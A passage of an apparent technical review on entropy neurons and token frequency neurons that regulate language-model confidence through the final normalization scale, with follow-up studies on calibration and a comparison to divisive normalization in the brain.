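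The main experiment measured how much of each neuron's influence passes through the normalization scale. The researchers replaced the neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. They called the average size of this change the total effect. Then they repeated the ablation but kept the normalization scale at its value from the original run. Whatever change in loss remained was the direct effect. The share of the effect that passes through normalization is

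1 − direct effect / total effect

Suppose the first token is correct and a neuron whose average contribution is zero has added the 4 in the state (3, 1, 4). Ablating it changes the state to (3, 1, 0) and lowers the loss from 0.49 to 0.32. If we hold the normalization scale at its old value, the logits don't change, so the direct effect is zero and the share of the effect that comes through normalization is 100%. For a neuron that has added the 1 in (3, 1, 0), the same calculation gives a share of about 15%.

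Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on 25,600 tokens of web text, comparing the six entropy neurons with 100 random ones. Total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the researchers chose the six from their weights alone, before measuring their effect on the output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a later result that agrees with it. Ablating three such neurons had no effect in a version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm.

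The comparison with 100 random neurons could have been more demanding, since few of them would have had unusually large output weights. Neurons that have large output weights but affect particular tokens would have been a better test of whether weight size alone produces the difference.

### The directions that the unembedding suppresses

GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps a 768-dimensional final state to 50,257 logits, so every direction of the state could affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the state into 768 perpendicular directions and find the factor by which the matrix amplifies each one. When the directions were sorted from most to least amplified, the factors dropped sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, leaving about a dozen directions with almost no influence on the logits. The researchers called these directions the effective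 null space, and found that all six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to it.

Next they dealt with the weakness of the random comparison by looking at every neuron in the final layer. They calculated what fraction of each neuron's output weights lay in the bottom 12 directions. The effects of the neurons with the largest fractions depended most on the normalization scale.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism does not depend on the extra steps in LayerNorm. In a test on 4,000 tokens, ablating some of LLaMA2's final-layer neurons noticeably changed its output entropy but rarely changed its top prediction.

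Normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma. Even the best examples of entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma worked mostly by changing particular logits. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that differences in architecture and training caused this variation but did not establish which ones.

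Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them, seems to enlarge the unembedding's null space. In a comparison of two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in whether training had used dropout, the version with dropout had lower amplification factors overall, and the gap was widest for the ten or so weakest directions. The comparison covered only the unembedding, however, and did not show that the model with dropout had more entropy neurons or stronger ones.

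The null space may also exist for reasons unrelated to confidence. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least in LLaMA2 models. Attention heads have to distribute a fixed amount of attention over earlier tokens, even if none is relevant. They usually put the excess on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer marks the first token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the suppressed directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it.

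When Cancedda removed the suppressed directions from the first token alone, the model's predictions became much worse. Swapping the same directions between texts for all the other tokens did not raise the loss as much. Cancedda concluded that these directions mainly serve attention sinks. Entropy neurons could still use them, since they write in the final layer, after the model has used the sink. But a null space in the unembedding is not by itself evidence that training has produced a mechanism for controlling confidence.

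### What the neurons do to right and wrong predictions

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is number 2378 in the final layer. Stolfo and colleagues measured its effect on individual tokens by clipping it, which means capping its activation at its average. Without clipping, the loss was slightly higher on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but much lower on some tokens for which the model had confidently predicted something else. In one passage, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" as the next token, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had the same two effects.

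Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. In the three-token example, lowering the gain to 0.62 raises the loss by 0.18 if the first token is correct and reduces it by 1.07 if the third is correct. If the second token never occurs, lower gain reduces the average loss when the third token occurs more than about once for every six occurrences of the first. The original probabilities, 0.73 and 0.03, implied only one for every 27. Hedging therefore helps an overconfident model but harms one that is already well calibrated.

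This pattern would appear for any neuron that lowered the gain, regardless of when it was active. A slightly lower gain raises the loss when the correct token's logit is above the probability-weighted average logit and reduces the loss when it is below that average, so it always worsens confident correct predictions and improves confident wrong ones. To show that the neuron responds to uncertainty, researchers would have to show that it is more active where the model is more likely to be wrong, after controlling for the model's existing confidence.

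The total and direct effects can't show whether a neuron makes predictions better or worse, because they use the size of the change in loss and ignore its sign. Stolfo and colleagues describe the neurons as calibrating the model, but in these experiments they measured entropy and loss, not calibration error. They also acknowledge that they had no precise definition of confidence and relied on rough proxies.

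### Repeated text

In the most detailed case study, Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from the web and repeated each one. GPT-2 Small detects the repetition, so its loss and entropy fall sharply in the second copy. The activity of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially at that point. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were among the final-layer neurons whose activity changed most.

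The researchers then clipped individual neurons during the second copy, holding each at or below its average activation from the first. Clipping neuron 2378 reduced entropy by up to 70%, while clipping two of the others raised it slightly. Entropy was already low before clipping, so the absolute reduction is smaller than it sounds, but it is still a large effect for one of the layer's 3,072 neurons.

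The effect was similar but weaker in ordinary text. In 1,000 web passages that contained a repeated six-token phrase, removing the neuron's extra activity cut entropy by up to 20%. These passages are a fairer test of whether hedging is useful, because a repetition in natural text may stop at any point. If an article mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has another "Mr.", the next word may well be a different name. When the text is an exact copy, the repetition always continues, so hedging mostly makes correct predictions worse. Another of the six neurons, number 2870, fires strongly only during the first few tokens of a repetition, when there is least evidence that it will continue.

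Neuron 2378 lowers the model's confidence, since ablating it makes the model more confident. But the neuron is most active here when the model is most confident, so someone who only recorded its activity might conclude that it signals or even causes certainty. In the terms used for brains, the ablation is good evidence that the neuron regulates the uncertainty of the output, but it doesn't show that the neuron's activity represents how likely the model is to be wrong.

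### What makes the neurons respond to repetition

Language models copy repeated text with induction heads. These attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will come next. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads also activate entropy neurons by forcing a head to attend only to the first token of the text. Induction heads tend to do this when they have nothing to copy, so the intervention effectively turns the head off.

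Turning off the strongest induction head reduced neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Turning off either of the next two strongest alone made little difference, but turning off all three lowered the activation almost to its level in the first copy. For comparison, the researchers turned off six other heads from the same layers, which had little effect on the neuron. The strongest induction head also clearly affected most of the other entropy neurons.

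To test what kind of information the neuron receives, the researchers also replaced the head's output with its average over the second copy, rather than turning the head off. This removes information about which token to copy, but keeps whatever the head's output has in common across all repeated text. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

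That signal isn't enough by itself to activate the neurons. Adding the average output during the first copy, when nothing was repeating yet, did not activate them much. For five of the six, the induction heads' direct contribution was also weak and often pushed activity in the wrong direction. The signal probably passes through other components in later layers, but Stolfo and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as preliminary.

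Repetition is also a narrow test, but *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) extended it to models that answer questions about a passage in the prompt, where a correct answer often copies words from the passage. In three models, ablating the five strongest induction heads lowered the activity of entropy neurons, while ablating five random heads had almost no effect. Ablating 30 entropy neurons reduced the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

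Kuleshova and colleagues also found that ablating the induction heads made correct answers less likely and raised entropy overall. The heads therefore raise the model's confidence by copying the right words and lower it by activating entropy neurons. Copying has the larger effect, so the neurons only partly offset the confidence it adds. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help determine how much a model copies from its prompt.

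### Token frequency neurons

Lower gain moves a prediction towards equal probabilities for every token, which is a poor prediction when the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, most of them rare. Without information about the next token, a model would do better to predict each token as often as it occurs in general, with high probabilities for words like "the". Stolfo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy of Pythia 410M's prediction, the closer it usually was to these overall frequencies. They chose this model because its training text was public, which let them count how often each token occurred.

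They looked for neurons responsible for this shift, which they called token frequency neurons, using a method similar to the one for entropy neurons. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gave a list of numbers that are positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. After ablating a neuron, they adjusted the logits so that their overall match with this list stayed the same. If that removed much of the neuron's effect, the neuron acted through token frequency. In Pythia 410M, ablating some of these neurons changed the distance between the prediction and the overall token frequencies about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. GPT-2 Small also had token frequency neurons, but its entropy neurons affected this distance much more.

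This mechanism differs from gain because it adds to some logits and subtracts from others. Suppose three tokens have logits of 1, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and their overall frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%. Adding the centred logarithms of these frequencies changes the logits to about 2.07, 1.81 and −0.88, and the probabilities to 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03. The most common token becomes the top prediction, which a change in gain could not achieve because multiplying every logit by the same positive factor preserves their ranking.

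When neuron 417 in Pythia's final layer becomes more active, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which moves the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies and makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. In repeated text, however, ablating this neuron raised entropy, so there it was making the model more confident. Its effect on confidence depends on the current prediction much more than the effect of a simple gain change would.

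Other work on the unembedding supports the distinction. Cancedda notes that the direction LLaMA2's unembedding amplifies most is closely related to token frequency, whereas entropy neurons write to the directions it amplifies least. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) likewise finds a direction in the unembedding that pulls predictions towards overall token frequencies. That direction is spread over many coordinates of the final state, so no single neuron carries it. A neuron therefore changes the model's reliance on frequency only to the extent that it writes along that direction.

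A model can become less confident through gain, token frequency or both, and measuring its entropy won't show which. Stolfo and colleagues expect language models to have other mechanisms, because they examined only two types of neuron in the final layer during next-token prediction. They left question answering and reasoning, where confident errors do the most harm, to later research.

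## Follow-up tests of the entropy-neuron account

Stolfo and colleagues showed that entropy neurons can make a language model less confident by enlarging its final normalization scale. They left open how much of a model's calibration depends on these neurons, whether the neurons also do other jobs, and whether they explain why post-training (the instruction and preference training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) tends to harm calibration. Later studies have tested parts of all three, and the results only partly support a central role for these neurons.

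The studies that looked inside models used only dense models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Dense models use every weight to process every token. Many larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and entropy neurons could behave differently in them.

### Fixing the normalization scale

If entropy neurons work by changing the normalization scale, they should do nothing in a model whose scale never changes. Luca Baroni and colleagues built such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm calculates for each token with a constant s, its average over a batch of text:

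FakeLN(x) = w × (x − mean(x)) / s + c

The rest of the formula stayed the same. With s fixed, lengthening the vector in one direction no longer shrinks its components in other directions.

A model trained with LayerNorm breaks if all its normalization steps change at once, so Baroni and colleagues changed them one at a time and trained the model on web text in between to let it adapt. In GPT-2 Medium, they began with the normalization that feeds each layer's neurons, then changed the normalization that feeds the attention heads, and changed the final one at training step 188 of 500. They also penalized differences in standard deviation between tokens, because one constant suits every token only if their standard deviations are similar. They trained a control copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

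GPT-2 Medium predicted text almost as well without LayerNorm. On a filtered collection of varied documents, its loss was 2.64, compared with 2.54 for the original model and 2.57 for the control copy.

The three strongest entropy neurons were the same in all three versions of the model, and they still wrote mostly to directions that the unembedding barely amplifies. In the original model, ablating all three lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating them had no measurable effect on either. Since the neurons had kept their large weights, this is good evidence that they need a variable normalization scale to affect the output. Their effect also shrank in the control copy but did not disappear, so further training can weaken entropy neurons without changing which neurons a search of the weights would find.

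The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 for the original GPT-2 Medium, and its expected calibration error was 0.034. The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019, but gives a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is almost certainly 0.019, which means the error nearly doubled without LayerNorm.

The loss of three neurons can't account for most of this change. Ablating them in the original model lowers entropy by about 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the 0.33-nat drop. Other entropy neurons may contribute, but so may the extra training, since these figures compare the new model with the original and not with the control copy. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, entropy fell from 2.40 nats to 2.36 in the control copy, which kept LayerNorm, and only to 2.38 in the copy trained without it. Calibration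 error in GPT-2 XL rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

Baroni and colleagues made a more direct comparison in GPT-2 Small. They ablated the top three entropy neurons in the control copy, which lowered its entropy to about 2.785 nats, the same as the version without LayerNorm. The version without LayerNorm still had a loss about 0.06 higher. Before any ablation, the loss gap between the two on the full filtered collection was also about 0.06, so matching their entropy seems to have closed very little of it.

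Two models can have the same average entropy but different losses if one is more confident about the less predictable events. Suppose one event happens 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 has an average entropy of 0.50 nats and an average loss of 0.50. If the two probabilities are swapped, the entropy stays the same but the loss rises to 0.77. The remaining gap in GPT-2 Small could come from such misplaced confidence, or from the model having less information about the next token. Loss alone can't distinguish these explanations, so comparing calibration errors would be more informative.

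Normalization also limits confidence without special neurons. On three of about 10,000 documents, the version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm assigned some correct tokens such low probabilities that their losses reached thousands or millions of nats. These documents contained tokens, such as tabs, that were missing from the text used to retrain the model. A loss of a million nats means the correct token's logit was about a million below the highest. Ordinary LayerNorm gives every vector about the same size before applying its fixed weights, so the logits can't grow that far apart. The version without LayerNorm divides by a constant instead, so an unusually long vector produces unusually large logits and therefore extreme confidence.

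### Very large activations

Whenever a vector contains a very large activation, normalization shrinks everything else in it. Entropy neurons are one example of this general effect. The first token of a text, which usually serves as the attention sink, is an extreme case.

Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium jumps in length from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, making it nearly ten times as long as other tokens' vectors. If the extra length lies in new directions, the next normalization step shrinks the token's earlier content to about 14% of its previous size. This changes the gain on one token's vector inside the model, not on the logits.

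Without LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer. The penalty on differences between tokens encouraged this, but it also happened in runs without the penalty. The model no longer needed, or could no longer use, a huge activation there. Even so, most attention sinks survived. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Rescaling through normalization may help create attention sinks, but a trained model can largely keep them without it.

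### Small changes to the logits that alter the prediction

The entropy-neuron account also assumes that a neuron can write to directions the unembedding barely amplifies without affecting which token the model prefers. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested a closely related assumption, that changes that move the logits less also change the prediction less.

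Xu measured each change in two ways. The logit distance adds up the squared changes in all the logits, after subtracting their average change, so it counts every token equally. The second measure weights the changes by the model's probabilities. For small changes, it is approximately

F = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²

where δᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability and δ̄ is the probability-weighted average change. This quantity, called the Fisher term, is large only if the change moves likely tokens relative to one another.

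In Xu's example, a model must complete "She poured the milk into the". Suppose it gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 0.5 each. Three changes that move the logits by the same distance have very different effects.

| Change to the logits | Logit distance | Fisher term | Probabilities of "cup" and "glass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both "cup" and "glass" by 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Raise "cup" by 0.2 and lower "glass" by 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.60, 0.40 |
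| Raise one very unlikely token by 0.2 and lower another by 0.2 | 0.08 | about 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are implausible in any given context. The unembedding can therefore amplify a direction very little on average and still separate the two or three plausible tokens.

Xu tested ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu took the final state at the 128th token and sorted its directions by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. Xu then replaced the part of the state in the 5% of directions amplified least with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in randomly chosen directions. Xu held the normalization scale fixed, so any effect on the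 prediction had to come directly through the logits.

Changes in the weakest directions moved the logits only 9% to 29% as far as the random changes did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. They replaced the model's top token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. In a typical document the two kinds of change raised the loss about equally, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss from changes in the weakest directions.

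To find out why, Xu compared the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens. The weakest 5% of directions held several times the 5% of the difference that an even spread would give them. The loss rose in the same documents where these directions held more than 5%. The extra effect shrank when Xu raised the temperature, as expected if it depends on a few tokens having most of the probability.

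This result does not refute the account of Stolfo and colleagues, because the two null spaces differ. Theirs covered about 1.6% of GPT-2 Small's directions, and the unembedding barely amplified them. Xu's band is three times as wide, and in most of the ten models the amplification falls smoothly instead of dropping to nearly zero. On average, the unembedding amplified directions in the band a little more than half as much as typical ones. Xu also replaced everything in the band at once and did not ablate entropy neurons.

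The two Qwen models come closest to a direct comparison. Their weakest 5% includes two or three directions with almost no amplification, which held about 40% of the squared length of the change. When Xu left these directions out and matched the lengths again, the effect on the prediction rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of random changes in one model, and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in the other. The omitted directions had therefore added length without adding much direct effect, as an entropy neuron needs to do. They exist because the final RMSNorm has learned weights close to zero for a few entries of the vector. RMSNorm calculates its scale before it applies those weights, so a large value in one of these entries would lower the gain on every logit while having little direct effect on them. Ablation could test whether any neuron in Qwen uses these directions in this way.

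Xu's findings expose a weakness in the search for entropy neurons. The usual criterion, LogitVar, weights every token equally, so a neuron with a low LogitVar could still make "cup" more likely relative to "glass". Weighting the variance by the model's probabilities would catch such cases, but the result would depend on the text. The same problem might help to explain why normalization accounted for only 30% to 40% of the neurons' effect in Pythia models, where amplification falls smoothly across directions and leaves few that neurons can write to with little effect on the logits.

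### Copying from the prompt

Entropy neurons respond to repeated text, so they might affect whether a model copies from its prompt or relies on what it learned in training. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Zineddine Tighidet and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompts that state a falsehood and then begin to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They counted "Italy" as copying, "France" as using learned knowledge, and any other answer separately.

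The researchers looked for neurons with a low LogitVar and output weights that lay mostly in the unembedding's null space. They dropped the earlier requirement that the weights be large, because some of the best candidates in Llama-3-8B had smaller weights than other neurons in the layer. In Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, they chose 12 neurons, fewer than 0.2% of those in the final layer. They ablated these neurons by fixing each at its average activation, and compared the results with ablations of 100 random sets of 12 neurons.

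Ablating the entropy neurons made Phi-1.5 copy answers from the prompt more often. For example, it had completed a prompt about Kentucky's official language with "English", but after the ablation it answered "Japanese", the false answer in the prompt. Such switches were rare. Of the answers that had matched the model's own knowledge, 0.4% changed to copying, compared with 0.2% after random ablations. The effect was larger for answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge. Of these, 2.5% changed to copying, compared with 0.3% after random ablations. There is therefore little sign that these neurons keep a misleading prompt from overriding what Phi-1.5 knows.

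Shifts towards copying reached 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. The total number of changed answers exceeded that for about 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2. It exceeded that for only 92.5% of the sets in Pythia-1.4B and 91% in Mistral-7B, so chance is a reasonable explanation for those two results.

A change in gain can't explain these switches, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top token, and changing the gain doesn't change which token is on top. LayerNorm's learned offset makes a slight exception possible when two tokens are almost tied, but the largest shift was in Llama-3-8B, whose RMSNorm has no offset. The neurons must therefore have raised some logits relative to others. That effect may be small when averaged over the vocabulary but still change which of two leading candidates ranks first, as in Xu's experiments.

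The results suggest that some neurons classified as entropy neurons also help determine the content of a model's output. Since the selection rule ignored weight size, some of these neurons may not be the kind that Stolfo and colleagues described. Measuring how much of each neuron's effect passes through normalization would show whether the neurons that suppress copying also control gain.

### Calibration before the final layer

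Searches for entropy neurons have focused on the final layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) asked whether models start adjusting their confidence earlier. They used about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured accuracy and calibration error after every layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream as if that layer were the last.

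All four models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and went through a similar sequence. Accuracy rose and levelled off, calibration error grew, and then the error fell again in the last few layers. Joshi and colleagues call this final stage a "confidence correction phase".

| Model | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Layers 25–26 | Layers 26–28 | Layers 29–31 |
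| Llama-3-8B | Layer 17 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 24 | Layers 24–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Layer 27 | Layers 25–27 | Layers 28–31 |

Calibration began improving before the last layer in every model, so entropy neurons in layer 31 can't have produced all of the improvement. The pattern was less clear on other tests. On judgments about grammar, everyday causes and film reviews, Phi-2's accuracy kept improving until late in the network, so it was hard to separate better calibration from better accuracy.

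The rise and fall in calibration error could also be partly an artefact of the logit lens. A model never chooses a token directly from its layer-27 state, and nothing in training requires the final normalization and unembedding to produce sensible probabilities from that state. Accuracy can look normal even when the scale of the logits is wrong, because it depends only on which answer ranks first, but confidence depends directly on that scale. The apparent overconfidence in layers 25 to 28 may therefore show only that those states are not yet in the form that the unembedding was trained to decode. To show that later layers actively correct a model's confidence, researchers would need to ablate parts of those layers and measure the calibration of the final output.

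Joshi and colleagues did test one intervention, which was to add a small multiple of a "calibration direction" to Phi-2's residual stream. They computed this direction by taking the change that each of the last three layers makes to the residual stream, scaling the changes to the same length and averaging them. Adding it lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction derived from humanities questions also worked for other MMLU subjects and for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But similar directions did not give consistent improvements in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B.

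The calibration direction was not concentrated in the unembedding's null space, and Joshi and colleagues concluded that it reflects a different mechanism from entropy neurons. However, adding any vector at right angles to the final state lengthens that state and lowers the gain, so the calibration direction could still have this effect. In an overconfident model, lower gain could improve calibration regardless of the vector's direction. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether the direction itself matters.

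Joshi and colleagues also rebuilt Phi-2's unembedding without the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of its directions. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, while calibration error rose slightly in some layers and fell slightly in others. This seems to conflict with Xu's finding that changes in the weakest 5% often replace the top token. The task may explain the difference, because the model only had to rank four answer letters, and the weakest directions may do little to separate A from B even if they separate "cup" from "glass". The two studies also used different models, so settling the question would require a shared test.

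### Before and after post-training

Post-training changes how confident models are, and entropy neurons are an obvious candidate for the cause. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. From the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights in each model's final layer, they selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar.

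The lists of neurons before and after post-training largely overlapped, and the neurons on both lists had similar combinations of weight size and LogitVar. Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that post-training does not replace one set of entropy neurons with another. A neuron's output weights show what it does when it is active, but not how active it is. If post-training changed earlier layers so that a neuron added 1 instead of 4 in the three-coordinate example, the factor multiplying the logits would rise from 0.62 to 0.95. The model would become much more confident even though the neuron's output weights had not changed.

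In the control copy of GPT-2 Medium that Baroni and colleagues trained with LayerNorm in place, a search similarly found the same three top neurons as before, but ablating them had a smaller effect. The selection method may also be a problem, because Du and colleagues would have excluded neurons with small weights from Llama-3.1-8B, and Tighidet and colleagues found promising candidates with small weights in the closely related Llama-3-8B. A better test would run the same text through the base and post-trained versions, compare how active the neurons are, and ablate them in both.

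Other research suggests that the change involves more than the confidence of single tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues studied whether models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers. One way to measure this is to sample many answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. If 70 of 100 answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" amount to "Canberra", the model's confidence in Canberra is 70%. Base models were well calibrated in this sense on a range of open-ended questions, although they were trained only to predict the next token. Instruction tuning systematically broke this calibration, and so did step-by-step reasoning.

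Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to whether a model can predict its own answers. Before a base model starts answering a question about Australia's capital, it may already contain enough information to determine how often it would say Canberra and how often Sydney. Training on next-token prediction tends to bring those frequencies into line with the truth, because any simple adjustment that would improve them would also reduce the loss. With a long calculation, the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps, so training doesn't exert the same pressure.

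The result for step-by-step reasoning is hard to explain through entropy neurons alone. Asking a model to reason before it answers does not change its weights, so it has the same neurons either way. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the next token may be nearly certain even if the reasoning was wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* describes this kind of problem in mathematics, where individual token probabilities can be near their maximum and poorly calibrated, while patterns across the whole chain of reasoning more reliably indicate whether the answer is right. A neuron that lowers the gain on the final token would reduce the model's confidence in that token, but the new confidence would reflect the real chance of an error only if the neuron responded to uncertainty from much earlier in the text.

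## Comparing the brain's mechanisms with the transformer's

Brains and transformers could resemble each other in what gain is for, in the calculation that sets it, or in the parts that carry out the calculation. These correspond to the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between goal, algorithm and implementation, which Louie and Glimcher (2019) apply to normalization in the brain in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*. They conclude that different circuits and species share the algorithm. Many divide a neuron's activity by the activity of a pool of neurons, but they use different biological parts to do it.

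Entropy neurons' algorithm is closest to divisive normalization in sensory cortex, but their effect on confidence is closer to some proposed effects of neuromodulators.

### The equations side by side

*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) names LayerNorm and RMSNorm as the two main types of normalization in transformers. The table compares them with the cortical formulas and softmax. In the noisy cortical version, N is a constant plus the summed drive of the pool.

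| Operation | Formula | Effect of doubling every input |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical normalization | Dᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ Dⱼ²) | Weak responses grow, strong ones barely change |
| Noisy cortical normalization | (gᵢ / (N + noise))ᵖ | The same, and gain fluctuates less |
| LayerNorm | w × (x − mean) / standard deviation + c | Almost none |
| RMSNorm | w × x / RMS(x) | Almost none |
| Softmax | exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | The largest output grows at the others' expense |

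All five divide by a quantity pooled over many units, but they respond differently to a gain on their inputs. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) suggests that brain circuits could approximate softmax through divisive normalization, but notes that cortical circuits raise their inputs to a power, whereas softmax uses an exponential.

That difference affects confidence. Suppose two options have inputs of 2 and 1. If σ is negligible, the cortical formula with an exponent of 2 divides each squared input by the sum of the squares, which gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling both inputs leaves these shares unchanged. Softmax gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and doubling both inputs changes them to 0.88 and 0.12. A gain on the inputs therefore acts as an inverse temperature in softmax but not in the cortical formula, where the exponent has that role. This is because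 raising an input to the power n is the same as taking the exponential of n times its logarithm. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 changes the shares to 0.94 and 0.06.

The constant σ makes another difference. If σ is 0.1, two neurons with drives of 0.1 and 0.2 have responses of 0.17 and 0.67. Doubling both drives changes the responses to 0.19 and 0.76. The ratio is still one to four, but the total response T has risen from 0.83 to 0.95. Another brain area could use the total to work out how strong the input was:

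Σⱼ Dⱼ² = σ² × T / (1 − T)

With strong inputs, T is so close to 1 that a little noise would ruin the estimate, but T still carries the information when inputs are weak or moderate.

RMSNorm discards nearly all information about a vector's magnitude. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) describes it as a projection onto a sphere, apart from the learned weights and a small value added to prevent division by zero. In the population codes of Ma and colleagues, the total number of spikes shows how certain an estimate is. RMSNorm would remove that kind of signal, so any information about certainty in a transformer's final state has to be in its direction.

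### What published comparisons establish

Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, showed that one pair of equations covers several kinds of normalization:

v = z − (average of z over a set A)

output = v / √(σ² + average of v² over a set B)

For LayerNorm, both sets contain the whole layer and σ is zero. For batch normalization, an older method common in image networks, the sets span a batch of training examples. For divisive normalization, the sets contain only nearby units, and σ can be greater than zero.

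Layer normalization subtracts the average of its inputs, which the usual cortical formula does not do. If two neurons have drives of 0.1 and 0.2, subtracting the average gives −0.05 and 0.05. A firing rate can't be negative, and the second value is no longer twice the first. RMSNorm, which came later, skips the subtraction, so it is closer to the cortical formula in this respect.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether artificial networks benefit from the brain's constant. Adding σ to LayerNorm in a small recurrent network that predicted words reduced its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) from 149.1 to 118.8. In an image classifier with 100 categories, adding σ raised accuracy from 42.5% to 48.6%. When they let a deeper image network learn a separate σ for each layer, the values tended to shrink with depth and approached zero in the last convolutional layer.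 The constant therefore seems useful for learning, but perhaps less so near the output, where entropy neurons operate. These experiments measured how well the networks performed, not whether their confidence was justified.

Another reason LayerNorm is a better model of the brain than batch normalization is that it normalizes by a function of the current stimulus, as sensory systems do, while batch normalization relies on statistics from the training data. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, which models selective listening in people, uses LayerNorm for this reason.

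Shen, Wang and Navlakha (2021) make a broader comparison in *A Correspondence between Normalization Strategies in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*. They draw parallels at four scales: one neuron's activity, the strengths of its connections, a layer and a whole network. They argue that biological and artificial methods are functionally equivalent because both push networks towards using all their neurons equally. As a demonstration, they built an algorithm inspired by synaptic scaling, in which a neuron adjusts the strength of its connections to keep its activity stable. The algorithm performed competitively with existing normalization methods on several data sets.

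This is evidence that a rule from the brain can do the engineering job of normalization. But using neurons equally is a different function from adjusting confidence, and entropy neurons depend on an imbalance, since a few neurons with unusually large weights write to directions that the unembedding hardly uses.

*Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about inferring a shared function from similar activity. The researchers trained networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units to classify pictures of clothing whose brightness varied. LayerNorm improved accuracy, especially when brightness varied widely. The researchers then removed it and trained the inhibitory units to normalize the excitatory units' activity instead. The inhibitory units learned to do this, but the networks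 still performed worse than those with LayerNorm.

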